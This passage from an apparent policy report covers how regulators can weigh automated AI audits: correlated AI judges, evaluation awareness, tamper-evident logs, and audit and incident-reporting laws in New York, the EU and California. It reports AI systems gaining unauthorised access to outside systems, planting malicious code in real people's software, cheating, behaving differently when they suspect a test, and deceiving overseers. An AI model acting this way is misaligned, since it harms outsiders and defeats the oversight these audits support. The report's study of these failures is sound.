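How far a finding can be trusted also depends on which transcripts the software searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI search of about 141,000 transcripts, which led the company to disclose in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million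 that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was much more thorough, but a Claude model reviewing other Claude models would score low on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence.

### Testing with a different method

Different audit methods find different faults. In *AuditBench*, the agent with ordinary chat noticed in 60 of 64 runs that a model was withholding information out of concern for animals. When it was given summaries of Petri's conversations, it noticed this in only 37 runs. But the summaries helped it spot models that gave in to users who were wrong, raising its success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. Some agents relied too heavily on Petri's suggestions and explored less on their own.

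Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of their software, one that read only the task and one that also read records of agents attempting it. On average, the first version flagged 53 percent of the tasks in which the second had found a major fault. Because the two versions had different evidence, one finding nothing did not prove the other wrong. An official who gets conflicting results should find out what evidence each method had.

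A finding becomes much stronger when two methods agree, provided that their errors are independent. Suppose the regulator runs a second test, with the same 58 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-flag rate, on its 61 flagged systems. The second test flags about 7 of the 12 faulty systems and only 2 or 3 of the 49 sound ones, so about three in four of the systems flagged by both tests are faulty. But it also misses about 5 faulty systems that the first test caught, so the regulator should not treat a system as cleared because the second test did not flag it.

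### Why nine judges may count as two

Auditors often ask several AI models to judge the same transcript and then take a vote. This helps less than it seems if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, polling five members of one family usually reveals less about public opinion than polling five strangers.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If there are *n* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the panel is worth about

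*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. When *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated and every judge counts in full. When *r* is 1, all the judges make exactly the same mistakes and the whole panel is worth one vote. The formula works by comparing how much the average of the judges' errors varies with how much it would vary if the judges were independent. However many judges an auditor adds, the panel can never be worth more than 1/*r* votes.

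In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. In one task, they chose the better of two answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.44, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.3.

In the main experiment, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel of nine worth only 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because people disagreed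 about many of the pairs too. But on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

Using models from different companies did not prevent shared errors. Two models from the same company were only slightly more likely to share errors than two from different companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-written labels for online shopping, found a bigger difference. Among its 21 judges, which combined various models and instructions, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a judge from another company therefore probably helps, but an official should ask for the measured correlation instead of assuming that the judges are independent.

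The two studies differ on whether panels are worth using. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members, while Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the panel in every comparison. But an auditor may not know in advance which judge is best.

Ghanem and Al-Bander treat human review as a different kind of test because a person who repeats a check shares no software with the model. But people and models may struggle with the same difficult cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than would be expected by chance.

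The usefulness of the regulator's second test depends heavily on whether its errors are correlated with those of the first. If the two tests are independent, the chance that both wrongly flag the same sound system is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, the chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.44 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.3 percent, which is about nine times as high. The table gives the average results for the 1,000 systems, with the same correlation applied to the faulty ones.

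| What counts as an alarm | Faulty systems flagged, of 20 | Sound systems flagged, of 980 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags the system | 11.6 | 49.0 | 19% |
| Two tests flag it, with a correlation of 0.44 | 8.9 | 22.9 | 28% |
| Two independent tests flag it | 6.7 | 2.5 | 73% |

The 0.44 comes from a different kind of task, so the middle row is only an illustration. But in this example, a report that "two AI auditors agree" could mean either 28 percent or 73 percent, and an official cannot tell which without knowing how often the two auditors make the same mistakes.

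### When a model suspects a test

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, the share of transcripts in which signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice. That share was 43 percent, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

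Experiments have given mixed results on whether models behave better when they know they are being tested. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing signs that a model was aware of the test raised its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. Adding such signs lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. In a small and tentative trial, peralice told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of AI agents, and the model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

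Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling OpenAI's agents only that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change the results. Telling an agent what the test was measuring did change them substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. This may explain the drop in peralice's trial, since the message to Fable 5.2 also mentioned what the benchmark measured. Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. A model's beliefs about a test can therefore make it look worse than it is, as well as better.

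In the regulator's sweep, about 8 of the 939 systems that the audit did not flag are faulty, or 0.9 percent. If suspicion halved the detection rate to 29 percent, about 14 of 945 unflagged systems would be faulty, or 1.5 percent. If it cut the detection rate to 5 percent, the same as the false-flag rate, 2 percent of unflagged systems would be faulty. That is the same as the share among all the systems, so the regulator would learn nothing from a clean result.

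Experts can disagree about how to interpret a clean result even when they can study the same models. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software of real people outside the test. Newer models have since behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognize when they are being tested.

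A model's suspicion that it is being tested is not enough reason to dismiss its bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were not real. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A company that wants to dismiss a bad finding because the model "knew it was only a test" should have to show that the model behaves differently when the consequences are real.

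An official can ask the auditor how many transcripts contain signs that the model suspected a test, and whether the results differ in the other transcripts. This comparison is limited because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. If the company has kept records of real use, comparing the audit with them is a better check. Hsu and Arnesen discovered this way that the agents did worse in tests.

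## Keeping records that can prove what happened

An official can repeat an audit, read its transcripts or compare its results with real use only if someone kept the records. By the time a regulator opens a case, the auditor may have deleted the test files and the company may have replaced the model. Auditors have no settled practice to follow. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

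### What to keep

The file on an automated audit should contain at least these records:

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and the date of each test | Nobody can show which version had the fault |
| All prompts, including hidden instructions, and any documents or tools the model could use | Nobody can tell whether the test itself caused the behaviour |
| Settings, such as the degree of randomness and the length limit | A rerun may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the fault |
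| Full transcripts, with the files and code the model produced | Reviewers see only the excerpts the auditor chose |
| The judge model's version and instructions | A low score may reflect the wording of the instructions |
| Every run, including those that crashed or found nothing | A rare result can look like a regular one |
| A list of who copied, opened or changed each file, and when | The company can argue that someone tampered with the evidence |

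Transcripts can reveal problems that scores don't show. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used AI tools to search the transcripts of its own tests and found models cheating, as it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

An auditor can show that a file has not changed by computing its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor should do this as soon as the test ends and give the hash to someone outside the company, who can later compute the file's hash again and check that the two match.

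### Evidence that disappears

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence about an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The full text that a model receives with a request, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, is usually lost once the model answers, unless the software logs it. Logs last longer, if logging was switched on, and the documents a system searches may change from day to day. The model itself and its training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them. As a result, the people who first notice harm often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it.

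In an invented example, a financial firm uses another company's AI assistant, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer, which can examine the model, traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The firm has only its prompts and logs, from which it reconstructs part of what happened. The regulator has transcripts and a reported version number, then learns that the developer has already updated the model, so it can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why.

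Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide a verifiable, dated link between a model's behaviour and the exact version, settings and documents that produced it. The EU AI Act does not define a mechanism for this. Without one, the regulator has to assume that the model it tests is the one that caused the harm. A regulator that receives a credible finding should therefore ask the company to preserve the model and its logs at once, before deciding whether to open a case. Even a preserved model may not repeat its behaviour, so the original transcripts are still needed as evidence.

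### Unaltered, complete and relevant

An unaltered record can still be incomplete, and a complete record can still be irrelevant to the legal question. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates these differences with an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents. The firm claims a person approves every external email. Under its written policy, a person must approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email, and a separate server issues and records these permissions.

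The agent's own log appears to be unaltered. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry would break the chain, and the chain is intact. The firm could still have rebuilt the whole chain without detection, because nobody outside the firm holds an earlier hash to compare against.

The agent's log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The log may be missing one, or a person may have sent the fourth from the same account. The auditor needs another record to find out which.

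For one of the emails, the log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window. This looks like an approval but is not relevant to the policy, and the server has no record of permission for that email. If the server's records are complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim true would be much harder, because the auditor would need independent evidence covering every email the agent sent.

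A missing record does not prove a violation. The firm lost an hour of the server's records while moving its data, and those records might have included the permission for another email. Zhao thinks the auditor should report that nobody can tell whether that email broke the policy, and report the loss of the records as a separate failing.

### Agents that write their own records

The software that runs an AI agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only a log that the framework itself wrote. AI models made these judgements from the source code. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, but the study's human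 reviewers did not check this property.

To test whether a hash chain would detect false records, the researchers made one harness write them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain detected none of these changes, because the records were false when written and nobody altered them afterwards. Signed logs registered with an outside witness score 2 out of 3 for evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, but they also can't reveal that a record was false when it was written.

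Records can also be incomplete without deliberate interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether readers could spot altered records. They altered each of 115 records once, by removing something, changing something or adding something that never happened. Three AI models and a panel of people read the altered records and the originals, with three people reading each record. In a separate test, the researchers compared altered records with a second record kept outside the harness.

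| Checker | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority vote | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with an outside record (other runs) | 97% | 0% |

Gemini missed the fewest alterations, but it flagged two in five unaltered records. The researchers had chosen alterations that were hard to spot, so readers would probably do better against a careless forger. But in 74 to 91 percent of runs, the same AI models identified the software fault that the agent had been working on. An official might therefore find a record clear and useful without noticing that someone had altered it.

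The outside record logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program started, and every file changed. A simple program compared the two records, treating anything found only in the outside record as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a change. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. It also found SWE-agent's missing tool calls.

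The researchers fixed the rules for this test before the runs began. In an earlier test with records in five formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but, with only the exceptions named in advance, also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms shared a cause, and adding more exceptions reduced the total from 37 to one. A regulator that adopts this method for a new kind of log should therefore expect false alarms at first.

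Recording only the messages would not have been enough. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the outside record of the messages also contained the false result. The record of programs revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

All of this assumes that whoever keeps the outside record is honest. The researchers checked their record against the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched. That check would be much weaker if the audited company were also the model provider, since it would hold both copies. The study covered only five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes. But its main lesson also applies to an auditor's own AI agents, because the harness that runs them may hold the only record of what they did.

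### Janssen's criterion

Even a complete and honest log may not answer the question a regulator has to decide. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a report from July, sets out what a log must contain before it can do so. The criterion covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company's systems. A log can settle such a question only if it meets two conditions:

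- It labels the events in the law's categories, for example by marking a file as protected data and a recipient as external.
- It records the relation on which the answer turns, such as whether one document drew on another, or whether a permission was still valid when an agent used it.

Janssen's main example involves two AI agents in one organisation. Agent A can read a "deal room" of confidential information that could move share prices. Agent B can send messages to a trading desk. An information barrier is supposed to keep the deal room's contents from reaching the traders. The log shows that A read a file and B later sent a message, and that each agent had permission for what it did.

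The barrier failed only if B's message contained information that came from the file. If B had taken the information from a public news report instead, the log would contain the same entries, so nobody could tell from the log alone whether the barrier had held.

The log needs labels to show that A read confidential information and that B wrote to traders on the other side of the barrier. It also needs a record that B's message drew on A's file, because labels alone would not show that anything passed between A and B.

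The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a log that meets it may still be false, incomplete or wrongly labelled. Some links are hard to capture, such as when a person reads a figure on one screen and types it into another, or when a summary can no longer be traced to its sources.

Janssen excludes statistical questions such as fairness from the criterion, because they concern a pattern across many decisions. The criterion therefore doesn't cover whether the hiring model rejects too many women, but it does cover whether a recruiter could have stopped a particular applicant from being rejected. For that, the log would have to show who had the authority to intervene and how much time they had.

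The July version contains no experimental results. Janssen plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different records. One panel will see a plain log, another will also see the links between events, and the third will see the log, the links and legal labels. If the panel with the plain log answers questions about relations just as well as the panel with the full record, Janssen will treat the criterion as false or trivial.

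Part of the criterion is true almost by definition, since nobody can read a fact from a record that does not contain it. The criterion is probably useful mainly for designing logs before anything goes wrong. An investigator can often add legal labels later, for example by checking what was in the deal room, but may be unable to reconstruct a link that nobody recorded.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

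The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, providers must design these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the systems in use.

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Providers have a similar duty under Article 19, and Article 21 requires them to give authorities access to the logs on request (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026).

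None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that bought a hiring model in 2026 might therefore never have to keep the model's logs under the Act.

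Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves what to record. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions they still have to answer, including how detailed the logs should be, whether they cover outside AI components and who may read them.

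Neither article requires a second record from an independent source. Janssen points out that Article 12 also does not expressly require legal labels or links between events. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors omit how people delegated work to a system and supervised it. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international logging standard was in final draft and its European counterpart was awaiting approval.

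Six months may also be too short. In the invented hiring case, the vendor's update came a month after the audit, and the investigators needed records from before the update. If they had asked seven months after the audit, an employer that kept logs for only six months would have had none of those records. By contrast, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

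Articles 12 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover the logs that a high-risk system generates, but not an outside auditor's prompts, judging instructions or discarded runs. Whoever commissions an audit should therefore agree with the auditor before the first test on who will keep those files and for how long.

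## What the law requires after an audit

Most current laws on AI audits and incident reports do not require anyone to repair a faulty system. New York City makes employers publish an audit of their hiring software, whatever the result. The European Union gives a large online platform one month to respond to an audit that finds problems, but the platform can reject the auditor's advice if it explains why. California makes developers of the most advanced models report certain incidents, and New York State will do the same from January 2027. Neither state requires an outside audit.

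### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly independent audit of any automated tool that makes or substantially assists their hiring or promotion decisions. They must post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group.

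The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. In the invented hiring case, according to the employer's records, the model passed 30 percent of the men and 22 percent of the women. The men's impact ratio is therefore 0.30 / 0.30, or 1, and the women's is 0.22 / 0.30, or about 0.73.

An impact ratio of 0.73 is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that posts the ratio on its website and notifies candidates has done what the law requires, and it can keep using the model as long as it commissions a new audit each year. Other discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to bring a case under them.

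Some tools score candidates instead of passing or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, which can hide a large gap in who gets selected. Suppose a model scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1 for both groups. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15 percent for men and 5 percent for women, so the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

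### Why few employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, checked whether 391 employers had posted audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted the notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff.

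The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so these figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

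When outsiders find no audit, they cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot determine how many are required to.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, although the law does not specify whether each job advertisement or applicant counts as a separate violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the people suing. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but could not find out why.

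If employers tend to withhold bad results, the published results will make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the Cornell study collected were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule, yet auditors in the companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated that rule.

*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with auditors and people who knew how the law was drafted. The institute and its partner, Data & Society, found only about 20 employers that had published an audit. One interviewee said lobbying by large employment companies had narrowed the law's scope. Early drafts made the vendors that build the tools responsible for audits, but the final law made employers responsible, and they often cannot get the data an auditor needs.

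Groves did find some benefits. The law gave auditors a standard test and led some companies to adopt broader checks on their AI. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

### What the published audits could miss

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, because one report may cover several tools or jobs. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This contradicts the Cornell figures less than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and one low ratio among dozens is enough to put it in the 53 percent. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

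Missing data could change many of these results. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a ratio could move if all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If *s* of the group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

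*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 known Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, the most selected group. The published ratio would be 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their race and all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 40/150, if none of the 50 were selected, to 90/150, if all were. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By this calculation, 70 percent of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that assuming all the missing applicants belong to one group is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

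An audit may also contain little or no data from the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers set different pass marks. When there are too few records, auditors can use test data, and the rules give them a lot of freedom in creating it. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

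The law sets a yearly deadline for audits, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some companies posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all in one public place. The agency could then see who had missed a deadline, but it still would not know about employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt.

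### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, reviewed complaint records, and called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

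The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, on issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. Nobody has proved these violations, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

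The agency mostly cited a lack of resources. Six months before the Comptroller reported, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that DCWP was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga also said, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), that DCWP had received few complaints and would take an "education-first approach". The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted and candidates may not know that a tool assessed them.

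DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether companies renew their audits. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under Local Law 144 and would gain from stricter enforcement.

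Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Levine has made algorithmic decision-making one of the agency's priorities. A more active agency could catch employers that skip or misreport an audit, but Local Law 144 would still not let it order an employer to fix a biased tool.

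### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires more of a company after a bad audit. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company complies with the Act, including its rules on assessing and reducing the risks that its recommendation and moderation algorithms create.

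A platform chooses its own auditor, but Article 37 rules out any auditor that has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, or has audited it under the Act for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the Commission's detailed rules, failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that missed one reporting duty can receive the same opinion as one that ignored serious risks to children, so an official needs to read the conclusions on each obligation.

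Unless the audit opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report explaining what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. It must send the audit and implementation reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and publish both within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the published versions, but it must send the authorities the full text and explain the deletions.

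Suppose an auditor tells a video platform on 1 September that its recommendation algorithm keeps showing self-harm videos to teenagers, and recommends turning off personalised recommendations for under-18s by March. The platform has until 1 October to respond and until 1 December to publish. It might respond that it will add warnings to the videos instead. Article 37 gives the auditor no power to overrule that choice. The Commission could fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, but only after opening a case and establishing that the platform had broken the Act.

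No well-documented fine appears to have been based on an Article 37 audit. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, did not begin with one. The Commission opened that case in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, before platforms had to publish their first audits. Audit reports may still help the Commission decide what to investigate. In New York City, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in 2025.

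The quality of the audits may also limit their use as evidence. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that established audit firms might reduce the work to standard checks, or spread it among so many subcontractors that researchers' more ambitious methods would be lost.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services, including their algorithms, but not to have a yearly audit like the one in Article 37. The regulator, Ofcom, can order a report from an outside expert at the platform's expense, but it does not have to. Ofcom can choose the expert itself, which avoids the main weakness of Article 37.

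### Incident reports in California and New York State

California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act cover the most advanced AI models and rely on companies to report their own incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. The amended RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely.

| | California: SB 53 | New York State: RAISE Act |
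|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
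| Outside audit required | No | No |

When California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours, the developer must send it to an authority that can act, such as the police. The law's reporting duty covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million face fines.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of these four events:

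- Someone accesses, changes or removes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

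A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

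This definition excludes most of what an automated audit would find. Suppose Petri prompts a model to deceive its developer, and the model disables a simulated monitoring system. The developer has no incident to report, because the test was designed to elicit that behaviour. The exclusion is understandable, since developers might run fewer tests if they had to report every alarming transcript. But a developer can then have strong evidence of a dangerous tendency and not have to report an incident to the state until the model behaves that way outside such a test. Even the theft of a model's weights counts under the first item only if someone is injured or killed.

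Other parts of SB 53 can give an audit some legal effect. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and whether they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe any role that outside evaluators played. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. A company that promises in its framework to delay a release if a test finds a certain dangerous ability must therefore do so, but one that promises only to "consider" the result has to do very little. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

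The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, so outsiders will not be able to use the reports to check how a particular company responded.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model, but none was law as of December 2026. Each would set up evaluations and a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an analysis from the news outlet Transformer.

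SB 53 and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act differ most in when the government would become involved. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a developer with a bad test result would have to persuade the regulator that the model was safe enough. Under SB 53, the developer can release the model unless its own framework prohibits the release.

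The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models before release. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

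Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The lack of standards would give the regulator flexibility while testing methods are still changing. It could also make a decision to block a model harder to defend, because the company could argue that no rule set the result it had to achieve.

### Do audits without consequences do harm?

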